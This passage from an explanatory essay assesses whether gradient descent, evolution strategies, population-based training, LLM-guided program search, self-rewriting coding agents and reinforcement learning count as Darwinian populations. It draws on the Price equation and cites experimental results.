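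Whitelam and colleagues conclude that mutation and selection can follow the gradient without a population. However, two networks briefly compete for one place in their procedure, so they may count as a very small Darwinian population. Gradient descent involves no such competition because it never produces a rival network.

### Averaging the offspring

*Evolution strategies* are a family of methods that do test rival networks. The earliest version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Versions now in use for large networks usually combine many offspring. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use the following steps:

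1. Create N variants of the current network by adding small random noise to every parameter.
2. Score each variant on the task.
3. Convert each score to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average.
4. Average the N sets of noise, weighting each by its variant's z-score, and move the original network in that direction.
5. Discard the variants and repeat.

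In symbols, if variant i has noise σεᵢ and z-score Zᵢ, the update is:

θ′ = θ + (η/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Evolution strategies are much closer to selection than gradient descent is. If the step size η is half the noise scale σ, a common choice, the update exactly equals the selection term of the Price equation for a population in which a variant's relative fitness is 1 + Z/2. A variant one standard deviation above average counts as having 1.5 times the average number of offspring, and one equally far below counts as having half the average. (The comparison fails for a variant more than two standard deviations below average, which would need a negative number of offspring.) The variants exist, they differ in their parameters, and these differences cause them to influence the next generation to different degrees.

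The difficulty is in the fourth step, which merges all the variants into one network. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the variants "pseudo-offspring" because each one only contributes to an average instead of reproducing. If there are 30 variants, every member of the next generation has the same 30 parents, so the most successful variant doesn't start its own lineage. Similarly, when a fisherman copies what most of his neighbours do, no particular neighbour is the parent of his habit.

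The variants are barely separate objects even while they exist. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed that generates each variant's noise, and add and remove the noise one layer of the network at a time. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes a faster method, EGGROLL, in which all the variants share one set of weights and each adds its own compact correction. This dependence does not rule the variants out as members of a Darwinian population, since viruses also depend on outside machinery. But it makes the central network look more like the thing that persists, and the variants more like measurements of how changes to its weights affect performance.

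Zhang and colleagues tested how good these measurements are by training a network with about 3.3 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits. With 10,000 variants per step, the correlation between the update and the true gradient was only 3.9%. The network still labelled 96.99% of test images correctly after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. When they added enough random noise to gradient descent to produce the same low correlation, its learning curve nearly matched the evolution strategy's. At least with small perturbations, the strategy behaved like gradient descent with a very noisy gradient.

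### Thirty variants of a language model

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to *fine-tune* language models with billions of parameters, training existing models further on a particular task. They used only 30 variants per step, far fewer than researchers had long assumed would be necessary for models of that size. On Countdown, a task where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, a model with three billion parameters improved from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy. The best result from the two standard reinforcement-learning methods they tried was 32.5%.

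That advantage has not always appeared. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown. It reached 75.1% accuracy with 100 steps of an evolution strategy and 74.5% with GRPO, one of those reinforcement-learning methods. But the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO did.

Most of this movement was drift. For parameters that do not affect the score, Hoy and colleagues show that the update is a random walk, whose expected length after T steps in a model with d parameters is:

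η √(dT/N)

With their settings, this formula gives about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, so random movement accounts for nearly all of the change. This movement comes from hitchhiking. A variant's z-score applies to all of its noise, so if a few useful changes raise its score, billions of irrelevant ones get the same weight. With more variants, the irrelevant changes would cancel out more, just as drift is weaker in larger populations.

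The drift may be harmful. After training on four tasks in a row, the evolution-strategy model scored 73.8% on a test of general knowledge, down from 77.5%, while the GRPO model's score had risen slightly. But the evolution-strategy model did better on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of earlier skills to large, dense parameter changes, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that nobody has established distance as the cause.

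### When every offspring is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found a sharper difference from ordinary selection. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, again with 30 variants per step, and compared every variant with its parent. Partway through training, all the variants were consistently worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

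For example, suppose the parent network has 1,000 parameters, and its loss is half its squared distance from the best possible network. At a distance of 1, its loss is 0.5. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter moves a variant about three units away in a nearly random direction, which raises its loss to around 5.5. Even the best of 30 variants will have a loss of about 5. But variants whose noise points slightly towards the best network tend to score a little better. Averaging the noise, weighted by each variant's z-score, keeps that shared tendency and cancels much of the rest. A small enough step in the resulting direction (η = 0.01) lowers the parent's loss to about 0.498 on average.

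If these variants had to reproduce for themselves, the population would get much worse. The improvement appears only in the merged network, which was not among the variants tested. Dailey and colleagues also tried using only the noise from the best of the 30 variants, scaled down to a normal step. In this version one successful variant could most clearly be called the parent, but the model improved less than when they averaged all 30.

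With less noise, some variants were better than the parent, but training was much slower because differences between the variants' scores were harder to distinguish from irregularities in the landscape.

### Whether matching averages is enough

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues that gradient descent is what evolution becomes in the limit, and that backpropagation is just a far more efficient way to calculate the same update. There is a good case for this view. Lewontin's principles do not specify a mechanism, so if gradient descent moves a network to the same point that selection would have moved a population's average, it may seem arbitrary to require an actual population. The match also extends to the finished networks in Whitelam and colleagues' experiments, so it is more than a loose analogy.

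Frank offers a more general argument for the similarity. Starting from the Price equation, he derives a law that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves each parameter. The bias, b, includes effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In an evolving population, M contains the variances and covariances of the traits, so a trait that does not vary can't respond to selection. In gradient descent, M is the learning rate. Newton's method uses the inverse of the curvature as M, so it takes shorter steps where the surface curves sharply. The imaginary population of parameter vectors is a simple case in which M is v and f is −s∇L.

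This unification explains why strategies that biologists and engineers developed separately often have the same form, but it can't settle whether gradient descent is Darwinian. Frank says that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It also applies to Bayesian updating and Newton's method, so if fitting it made a process Darwinian, almost every systematic method of improvement would be Darwinian.

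The law also allows M to come from different sources. In a population, M is the variance among the members, so selection stops if they all become identical. In gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which a programmer chooses, and the network keeps changing even though there is only ever one. Frank correctly regards the two processes as mathematically equivalent, but Godfrey-Smith's classification is about this difference between them.

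Averages can also match when the causes differ. In Nettle's simulations, songs became simpler at almost the same rate with or without selection for simplicity. Gradient descent similarly reproduces the average effect of selection without any selection. It fails Godfrey-Smith's causal test because there are no differences in reproduction for variation to cause. A biologist can use the breeder's equation to predict the height of next year's plants without breeding any. Gradient descent also makes the change it predicts, but a calculated slope causes that change rather than the success of any variant.

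In origin explanations, selection helps by spreading each improvement to many individuals in a population. Gradient descent produces improvements directly instead of spreading them, so the loss, the data and the shape of the landscape have to explain a trained network's abilities. The match therefore supports borrowing mathematics between the two fields, but not counting gradient descent as even a minimal Darwinian population.

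Evolution strategies have a better claim to being Darwinian than gradient descent does. They generate variants, and the variants' success causes the next change. They also meet Charbonneau's two requirements, because each step generates new members and the central network retains the effects of earlier selection. But they lack separate lines of descent, so they resemble Roughgarden's model of animals that return their microbes to a common pool. They are best classed as a marginal case.

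### Scores on each axis

In the table, the loss or task score stands in for fitness. The current vector is the only member of the population for gradient descent, while the variants in each step are the members for evolution strategies. The table also includes the direction of variation.

| Feature | Gradient descent | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| H | Undefined: there are no other members to compare with parent and offspring | Undefined: all the variants in a step have the same parents |
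| V | Zero: there is only one member | Medium: every parameter varies, but 30 variants cover few of the possible directions |
| C | High: the loss usually changes smoothly with the parameters | High: the noise is small, and averaging smooths out jumps |
| S | Undefined: there are no differences in reproduction to explain | High: variants' scores depend mainly on their own parameters |
| α | Undefined: there are no rivals | High: z-scores sum to zero, so one variant's gain is a loss to others |
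| Direction of variation | Strongly directed: a small enough step lowers the loss on the current batch | Undirected: the noise is random |

In gradient descent, H is undefined rather than low, because heritability is a slope and calculating it requires parents that differ. A low H would mean that offspring are unlike their parents, but successive vectors in gradient descent are nearly identical. H is also undefined for evolution strategies, even if we count the central network as the only parent, because a single parent has no variance.

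Some scores depend on the version of the method. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) used EGGROLL with more than a million variants per step, which greatly increases V. It also trained a language model whose parameters were all whole numbers. Ordinary gradient descent can't be applied directly to such a model, because the loss changes in jumps and has no useful slope. An evolution strategy works because it follows the average score of a cloud of variants, which changes smoothly as the cloud moves. Low continuity therefore hinders the merged network less than it would hinder a lineage of individual variants.

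The direction of variation can also change. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any useful direction. *Hyper-ES* (2026) identifies this as a reason for slow and unstable training. Its method searches only among combinations of directions already known to reduce the loss. This makes useful variants more common, but selection then explains less of any improvement, because part of it comes from whatever supplied those directions.

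## Population-based training and evolutionary search

Evolution strategies merge their variants into one network after every step. *Population-based training* keeps its networks separate and copies the better ones, so it has identifiable parents and offspring.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at the AI company DeepMind. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters, or *weights*, but people still have to choose settings such as the learning rate. Bad settings can ruin a training run, and the best values often change as training goes on. The method searches for good settings while the networks train:

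1. Create a population of networks with different random weights and different settings.
2. Train each network separately by gradient descent.
3. At intervals, score every network on the task.
4. Overwrite each network in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a random network from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random.
6. Resume training and repeat from step 3.

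Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with training the same number of networks at random settings without copying. Population-based training raised the best network's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of a 3D environment, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On six small StarCraft II tasks, it raised the score only from 36% to 39%. For English-to-German translation, it raised a standard quality score from 22.30 with carefully hand-tuned settings to 22.65.

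Some of the same researchers later used the method to train agents that reached human level in Quake III Capture the Flag and grandmaster level in StarCraft II. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that the method has had little use in the later stages of training language models. They trained populations of eight language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. On all four benchmarks, the populations had higher average scores than eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

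### Splitting one round

Suppose five networks score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, an average of 70. Replacing the worst with a copy of the best raises the average to 78. If training then adds 10 points to each network, the average rises to 88.

To apply the Price equation, we treat a network that continues as having one offspring, itself. The worst network then has no offspring, the best has two, and the others have one each. The average is one, so these numbers are also the relative fitnesses. The average of w × Z is (0 + 60 + 70 + 80 + 180)/5 = 78, and subtracting the old mean of 70 gives a selection term of 8. Every offspring scores 10 points more than its parent, so the transmission term is 10.

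Selection and transmission are harder to separate if some networks learn faster than others. Suppose training adds 20 points to the best network and its copy, and 10 to each of the rest. The average ends at 92, and in the Price equation 8 points of the gain count as selection and 14 as transmission. But without copying, the average would have reached 82, so copying added 10 points rather than 8. The extra 2 points come from having a second fast learner, and they belong to the mixed term, which is part of selection in Okasha's version of the equation.

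The balance changes again if we track a setting, such as the learning rate, instead of the score. Gradient descent does not alter the learning rate, and multiplying it by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability leaves it the same on average. The transmission term is then about zero, so a steady trend in the average learning rate must come from differences in copying. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, which started from badly chosen settings, the typical learning rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.000027, although random changes were equally likely to raise or lower it. Lower rates may have helped the networks learn, but they may also have hitchhiked with good weights, because copying a network copies both.

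### Inheriting what a network has learned

A copy inherits the weights its parent acquired through training, so gradient descent produced much of what selection spreads. Biologists associate the inheritance of acquired traits with Lamarck, and Jaderberg and colleagues mention earlier "Lamarckian" algorithms that worked similarly. This inheritance does not make the process less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because he requires offspring to resemble their parents, whatever the cause of the resemblance.

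Copying weights also lets selection build on luck. A network that happens to discover a useful strategy stores it in its weights, and its copies inherit it, whereas an animal burned by lightning does not pass on its burns. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that lucky discoveries spread quickly through the population this way. Bourrat's requirement that selection act on unchanging intrinsic properties fits this case badly, because the weights keep changing but are still inherited.

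Xu and colleagues tested a version in which all eight models kept the same settings throughout, so they differed only through random events in training. With badly chosen settings, independent models averaged 40.9% on a set of puzzles towards the end of training, because they had lost most of their early gains. Copying alone raised the average to 70.1%, and also changing the settings raised it to 76.4%. Selection among these random differences was therefore enough to prevent most of the loss.

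A network inherits its parent's current settings but not the sequence of settings its ancestors had. In the translation experiment, the learning rate rose sharply and then gradually fell, much as it does in schedules experts design by hand, but this schedule existed only as the history of a lineage. When Xu and colleagues trained new models with fixed settings taken from a final population, the models did better than the original independent runs but worse than the evolving population.

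### Luck in the scores

Unreliable evaluation can lower S. Suppose the five networks are equally good and would each average 70 over many tests, but they happen to score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Copying the apparent best over the apparent worst raises the recorded average from 70 to 78, but it falls back to about 70 when all five are tested again. The selection term is 8 and the transmission term is about −8. S is low because success depended on which questions or game events each network happened to face.

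Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this problem in automated searches for *scaffolds*, programs that organize several calls to a language model. The searches tested each scaffold on a small set of competition maths questions and kept the one with the highest score. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, compared with about 5% for a simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The winners' scores also fell when Gideoni and colleagues retested them on the original questions, so the searches had partly selected for luck.

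Two obvious remedies are more testing and more cautious copying. In one version of population-based training, a network copies a rival only if a statistical test on their last ten scores shows a reliable difference. Xu and colleagues overwrite a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than both one standard deviation of the population's scores and 5% of the best score. If the gap is smaller, the model keeps its weights and only its settings may change.

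### Small populations and borrowed machinery

Training a network takes a lot of computation, so populations are small, and copying quickly uses up their variation. In a population of ten that follows the 20% rule, every network would descend from a single founder after roughly 30 rounds even if scores were random. With 40 networks, it would take about 130 rounds. Real differences in performance make this happen faster. The translation experiment allowed about 200 rounds. Once all the networks share a founder, they differ only through changes since their last common ancestor.

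Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer networks gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. When Xu and colleagues increased their population from eight to 16, the highest test score on the puzzles rose from 79.4% to 81.0%. Some of that increase may be luck, since the larger population had more chances to produce an unusually high score.

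Like viruses, the networks depend on outside machinery to reproduce, and this machinery also determines how much they compete. The population has only as many places as there are computers to train on, so each additional copy displaces another network and α is close to one. Stored files also allow a kind of reproduction that is rare in nature: in Xu and colleagues' version, a model can copy an earlier state of any member, even one since overwritten. The copy takes its weights from that one parent, but each setting comes at random from either the parent or the model it replaces.

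### Training without copying

Xu and colleagues also removed copying but kept other parts of the method. The table shows results from the end of training on a mixture of maths, science, programming and instruction-following tasks. The last column shows the test score of the model that did best on a separate validation set.

| Version | Average test score | Test score of the best model in validation |
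|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, same settings | 49.3% | 56.8% |
| Different starting settings, no copying | 45.9% | 60.0% |
| Settings change during training, no copying | 52.2% | 57.0% |
| Full method | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Full method, repeated | 59.8% | 60.1% |

Copying clearly raised the average score. It had much less effect on the best model, which scored almost the same in the repeated run as in the population with different starting settings and no copying. On these tasks, selection therefore explains why most models ended up good (a distribution explanation) better than it explains how the best one arose (an origin explanation).

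Other tasks gave different results. On everyday tasks such as sending payments through simulated apps, the best model scored 86.9% with the full method and 81.6% without copying, so selection probably helped produce a better model as well as more copies of it. But on a harder set of the same kind, the best independent model scored higher than the best model from the full method, 68.4% to 64.2%.

### Random mutations and proposals from a language model

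A *genetic algorithm* applies selection directly to possible solutions, without gradient descent. It represents each solution as a list of numbers or symbols, favours high-scoring solutions as parents, combines parts of different parents, and makes random changes to the offspring, so its variation is undirected. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that replace the random changes with proposals from a language model. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the two usual operations, in which the model either edits one parent program or reads several and combines their ideas.

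The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, which runs programs and scores them. The system repeatedly takes good programs from its database, asks a language model to improve them, and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database. To preserve variety, the system can divide the population into "islands" or balance high scores against differences in features such as program length.

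*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

A language model does not always provide better variation than chance. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared a language-model system with a genetic algorithm that used random variation, in a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. On a measure of how much information the codes could store, the genetic algorithm scored 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the language-model system scored 704 after 213,000. Random search scored 299, but it differed in how it represented the codes as well as in lacking selection.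 The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language model, because its search also aimed at error protection and relied on an inaccurate estimate of that protection.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that evolves *coding agents*, programs that use a language model to edit software. The system is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead.

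The process begins with one agent. In each round, the system picks a parent, which uses its test results to choose an improvement and then edits a copy of its own code. The new agent joins a permanent archive if it can still edit code. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall as it has more offspring, which weakens selection to preserve variety. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed.

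After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the real software problems, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included making several attempts at a problem and adding better tools for viewing and editing files. The best agent's lineage included two changes that lowered performance before later ones raised it to a new high. A search that kept only the current best agent would have missed this route, just as a population on a local peak misses a higher one beyond a valley.

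One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides selection by the productivity of an agent's whole *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Another, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets agents rewrite the instructions and code that they use to propose changes, so the process that generates variation can itself vary and be passed to offspring.

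Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards for training a robot. They also removed the archive, so that each agent automatically became the only parent of the next one, as in a transmission chain. In another version, they kept the archive but fixed the code that proposes changes. The median results over five runs were as follows:

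| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Fixed method of proposing changes | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Removing either part eliminated most or all of the gain, so we cannot divide the improvement between selection and variation. The test without an archive removed both selection among agents and the chance to return to an earlier agent after a bad change. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Some of the full method's gain came just from correcting the format.

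### Searches that do not favour good parents

Gideoni and colleagues removed selection more directly from program search, using scores only to pick the best program at the end. One of their methods asks a language model for many independent programs. The other produces programs in batches and shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully.

Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple methods, independent sampling and a batch method, with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the batch method did so on six. Each simple method won eight of ten programming problems. How a problem was stated could matter more than the search method. On one problem, all three methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but after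 the researchers reformulated the problem, all three reached 0.3482.

There is also evidence that selection helps. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that favouring high-scoring parents worked better than either random search or always building on the best program so far. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a basic evolutionary method needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method on a circle-packing problem. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so some individual results might change with repeated runs.

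A simple calculation suggests that selection matters most when good variants are rare and can matter little when they are common. Suppose a good program needs six improvements, and a language model gets each one right half the time. About one program in 64 will have all six, so 100 independent programs will probably include one. Selection that tests and keeps one improvement at a time needs about 12 attempts, which is only moderately better. If random mutation supplies each improvement only once in 100 attempts, selection needs about 600 attempts, while independent sampling needs about a trillion.

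The family trees of evolved programs support this explanation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, each with 100 rounds. The best program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. These lineages are shorter than the long series of small improvements that Godfrey-Smith associates with paradigm populations, although a single step can change a program much more than a mutation changes an eye.

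### Scores for the three kinds of search

The table compares population-based training with plain genetic algorithms and with program search that uses a language model. The comparisons are judgements about typical versions, and particular systems may differ.

| Feature | Population-based training | Genetic algorithm | Program search with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | High: copies start with their parent's weights and similar settings | High: offspring usually keep most of their parents' symbols | Medium: the model may change one number or rewrite the whole program |
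| V | Low to medium: there are few networks, and they soon become closely related | Medium to high: cheap evaluations allow large populations | Medium: programs can take almost any form, but the model repeats itself |
| C | Medium: most small changes in settings are harmless, but some make training collapse | Varies: it depends on how the list represents a solution | Low to medium: a one-character error can stop a program from running |
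| S | High if scores are reliable, lower if they are noisy | High if scores are exact | High for exact mathematical scores, lower for tests of agents |
| α | High: each extra copy replaces another network | High: the population usually has a fixed size | Medium: programs compete to be parents, but an archive may keep the losers |
| Direction of variation | Strongly directed for weights, undirected for settings | Undirected | Directed: the model uses what it has learned about programming |

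Population-based training is clearly at least a minimal Darwinian population, and it has a much stronger claim to be one than gradient descent or evolution strategies. If we consider only its settings, it also scores well on most of the features of a paradigm population. But there are usually at most a few dozen settings, so selection can tune the training process but can't build anything like a new organ. The weights can encode far more complex abilities, but gradient descent makes most of the changes to them.

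Of the three, a genetic algorithm with a large population and a smooth landscape comes closest to the paradigm corner, because its mutations aren't biased toward useful changes and improvements accumulate only if selection preserves them. Program search can produce a much wider range of forms, but its language model has learned from code that people wrote and improved. Some of the selection that explains a good program may therefore have happened among human programs before the search began.

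## Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an *agent*, which may be an animal or a program, learns from the results of what it does. An *action* is anything it can choose to do, and a *reward* or *payoff* is a number that is high when the result is good. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in a given situation. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently seems best. An agent needs some exploration because nobody tells it which action would have been right.

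The idea that reward selects behaviour is older than computers. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop, for example. At first they scratched and pushed at everything, but over repeated trials they pulled the loop sooner. According to his *law of effect*, behaviour becomes more frequent when it has good outcomes and less frequent when it has bad ones.

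B. F. Skinner connected this law with evolution. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an animal's behaviour strengthen or weaken that behaviour. In *Selection by consequences* (1984), he called this "a second kind of selection by consequences", counting natural selection as the first and the evolution of cultures as the third. Natural selection suits animals only to conditions like those their ancestors lived in, whereas conditioning lets them acquire behaviour that suits new ones.

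### Cross's rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross published a learning rule that makes the comparison exact. Let pᵢ be the probability of action i and uᵢ its payoff, which lies between 0 and 1, and let η be the learning rate. If the agent takes action i, pᵢ rises by ηuᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If it takes some other action j, pᵢ falls by ηuⱼpᵢ. Weighting each case by its probability gives the expected change:

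E(Δpᵢ) = pᵢ · ηuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pⱼ · ηuⱼpᵢ

The sum runs over all the other actions. Every term contains ηpᵢ, and what remains after taking it out is uᵢ minus the average payoff under the current policy, ū. Therefore:

E(Δpᵢ) = ηpᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This has the form of the *replicator equation*, which evolutionary theorists use to model populations of asexual types. In that equation, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to the difference between its fitness and the population's average fitness.

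Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each with a probability of 0.5. Their payoffs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent takes the better action, that action's probability rises by 0.04. If it takes the worse one, the better action's probability falls by 0.01. The expected change is a rise of 0.015, which matches the formula: 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5). If we treat the probabilities as shares of a population, the whole change belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, whereas in gradient descent the whole step belonged to the transmission term.

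*Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proves that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, where the steps become very small and frequent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) adds that this convergence holds over any fixed, finite period.

Luck matters when the steps are larger. Suppose the better action starts with a probability of only 5%, and the rule multiplies that probability by 0.98 each time the agent takes the other action. The agent then has about an 8% chance of never trying the better action. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces that chance to less than one in a billion. A low learning rate protects a rare, useful action from accidental loss, as a large population protects a type already present in many copies.

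Exploration also has a biological counterpart in mutation. Garrido-Merchán describes agents that keep exploring at a constant *temperature*, a setting that makes their choices more random as it rises. Their policies follow the replicator equation with an extra term that pushes all the action probabilities towards equality, as mutation between types would. With payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.2, the probability of the better action settles at about 95% instead of reaching 100%.

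### Ordinary policy gradients

Language models and many other agents calculate the probabilities of their actions with a *softmax* function. Each action has a score z, and its probability is proportional to e^z. An ordinary *policy gradient* changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the resulting equation resembles the replicator equation but does not match it exactly.

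For two actions, if p is the better one's probability and d is the difference in payoff, the two methods change p at these average rates:

Cross's rule: ηp(1 − p)d

Softmax policy gradient: 2ηp²(1 − p)²d

The softmax agent learns half as fast when p is 0.5 but only about a fiftieth as fast when p is 0.01, so it is much harder for a rare action to become common.

With three actions, the best one can even become less likely. Suppose their payoffs are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their probabilities are 5%, 75% and 20%. With a learning rate of 0.1, Cross's rule raises the best action's probability to about 5.2% on average, but the softmax gradient lowers it slightly, to 4.98%. The second action is so common that its score rises much faster, which reduces the probability of both others. An action's success therefore depends partly on how common it already is.

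The *natural gradient* removes this difference because it measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the scores. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this correspondence to build a learning rule for neural networks.

### Whether actions reproduce

The replicator equation tracks the shares of different types, whatever makes those shares change. Biologists apply it to organisms that reproduce, but it is less clear that a cat's loop-pulling reproduces.

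Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, proposed that selection in biology, immunity and behaviour consists of repeated cycles in which things replicate with variation, and their interaction with the environment makes some replicate more than others. Antibodies fit this account easily, because immune cells that bind an invader multiply. Hull and his co-authors later conceded that operant learning poses more serious problems. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, which treats an animal's behaviour as a population, lists recurrence among the basic elements of an evolutionary process. Recurrence is easier to find in behaviour than replication is, since a cat can clearly pull a loop again.

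Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, distinguish selection in a broad sense from evolution, a distinction that the general account blurs. George Price wanted a theory of selection broad enough to include tuning a radio to one station among many. In this sense, learning is selection if rewarded behaviour becomes more probable. *Units of evolution*, however, must multiply, pass on their characteristics and vary. Fernando and colleagues discuss a model in which connections between brain cells change according to how their activity covaries with reward. The model leads exactly to a replicator equation, but they find no units of evolution in it because it selects from a fixed stock and never generates anything new.

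They think the difference matters because copying makes it possible to search a huge space from a small sample. There are 20^100 possible proteins with 100 amino acids, far too many to make and test. In simulations of RNA, a population of about 10,000 molecules typically reached its target after about 100 generations of mutation and selection. Selection from a fixed stock of actions can't search this way. Animal trainers get further by *shaping*. To teach a pigeon to turn in a circle, they reward a slight turn, then only larger ones. Each reward makes similar movements more common, and some of these go a little further.

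Cross's rule shows that the equation can't settle whether actions reproduce. After an action with payoff u, the rule in effect combines the old policy, with weight 1 − ηu, and the action just taken, with weight ηu. An agent could therefore follow it without storing any probabilities, as follows:

1. Keep a list of past actions and their payoffs.
2. Repeat the most recent action with probability ηu.
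3. Otherwise, go back to the action before it and apply the same test with that action's payoff, and so on.
4. If no past action passes, choose according to the original policy.

Each repeated action then has exactly one parent. While both actions are about equally common, a performance rewarded with 0.8 has 1.6 offspring on average, and one rewarded with 0.2 has 0.4. This is a minimal Darwinian population of performances. Another agent could store only two probabilities and behave identically. Its performances would have no particular parents, because each would depend on a probability that all the earlier performances had helped to change. Whether a real animal's actions reproduce therefore depends on how its brain stores what it has learned.

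### Answers scored against their group

Current training of language models raises the same question on a much larger scale. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the "workhorse" for improving how language models reason. Its developers omitted the separate network that earlier methods used to predict rewards, and compared answers with one another instead. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) names the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among the systems trained with it. A typical round has these steps:

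1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model, say eight.
2. Give each answer a reward, such as 1 if an automatic checker accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Use gradient descent to make answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.
5. Sample new answers from the updated model.

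If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, a correct answer scores only +0.58. If all eight are correct, they all score zero, and *RePO* (2025) points out that the learning signal from that question shrinks.

Normalization creates only part of the competition between answers. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so an answer can become more probable only if others become less so. Cross's rule has this kind of competition without any normalization. If trainers used the raw rewards, eight different correct answers would all tend to gain probability at the expense of answers the model had not sampled. Subtracting the average makes the scores in a group sum to zero, so the eight also compete with one another.

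Even this effect largely disappears over many groups. Each answer's own reward makes up an eighth of the average, so subtracting the average reduces the expected update by an eighth but does not change its direction. Subtraction mainly helps by making individual updates less erratic. Dividing by the standard deviation has a more lasting effect, because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

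The eight sampled answers vary, and their rewards affect what the model writes next. But one update merges the effects of all eight, as in evolution strategies, so the answers do not start separate lines of descent. The group is therefore a marginal Darwinian population, even though its members compete intensely.

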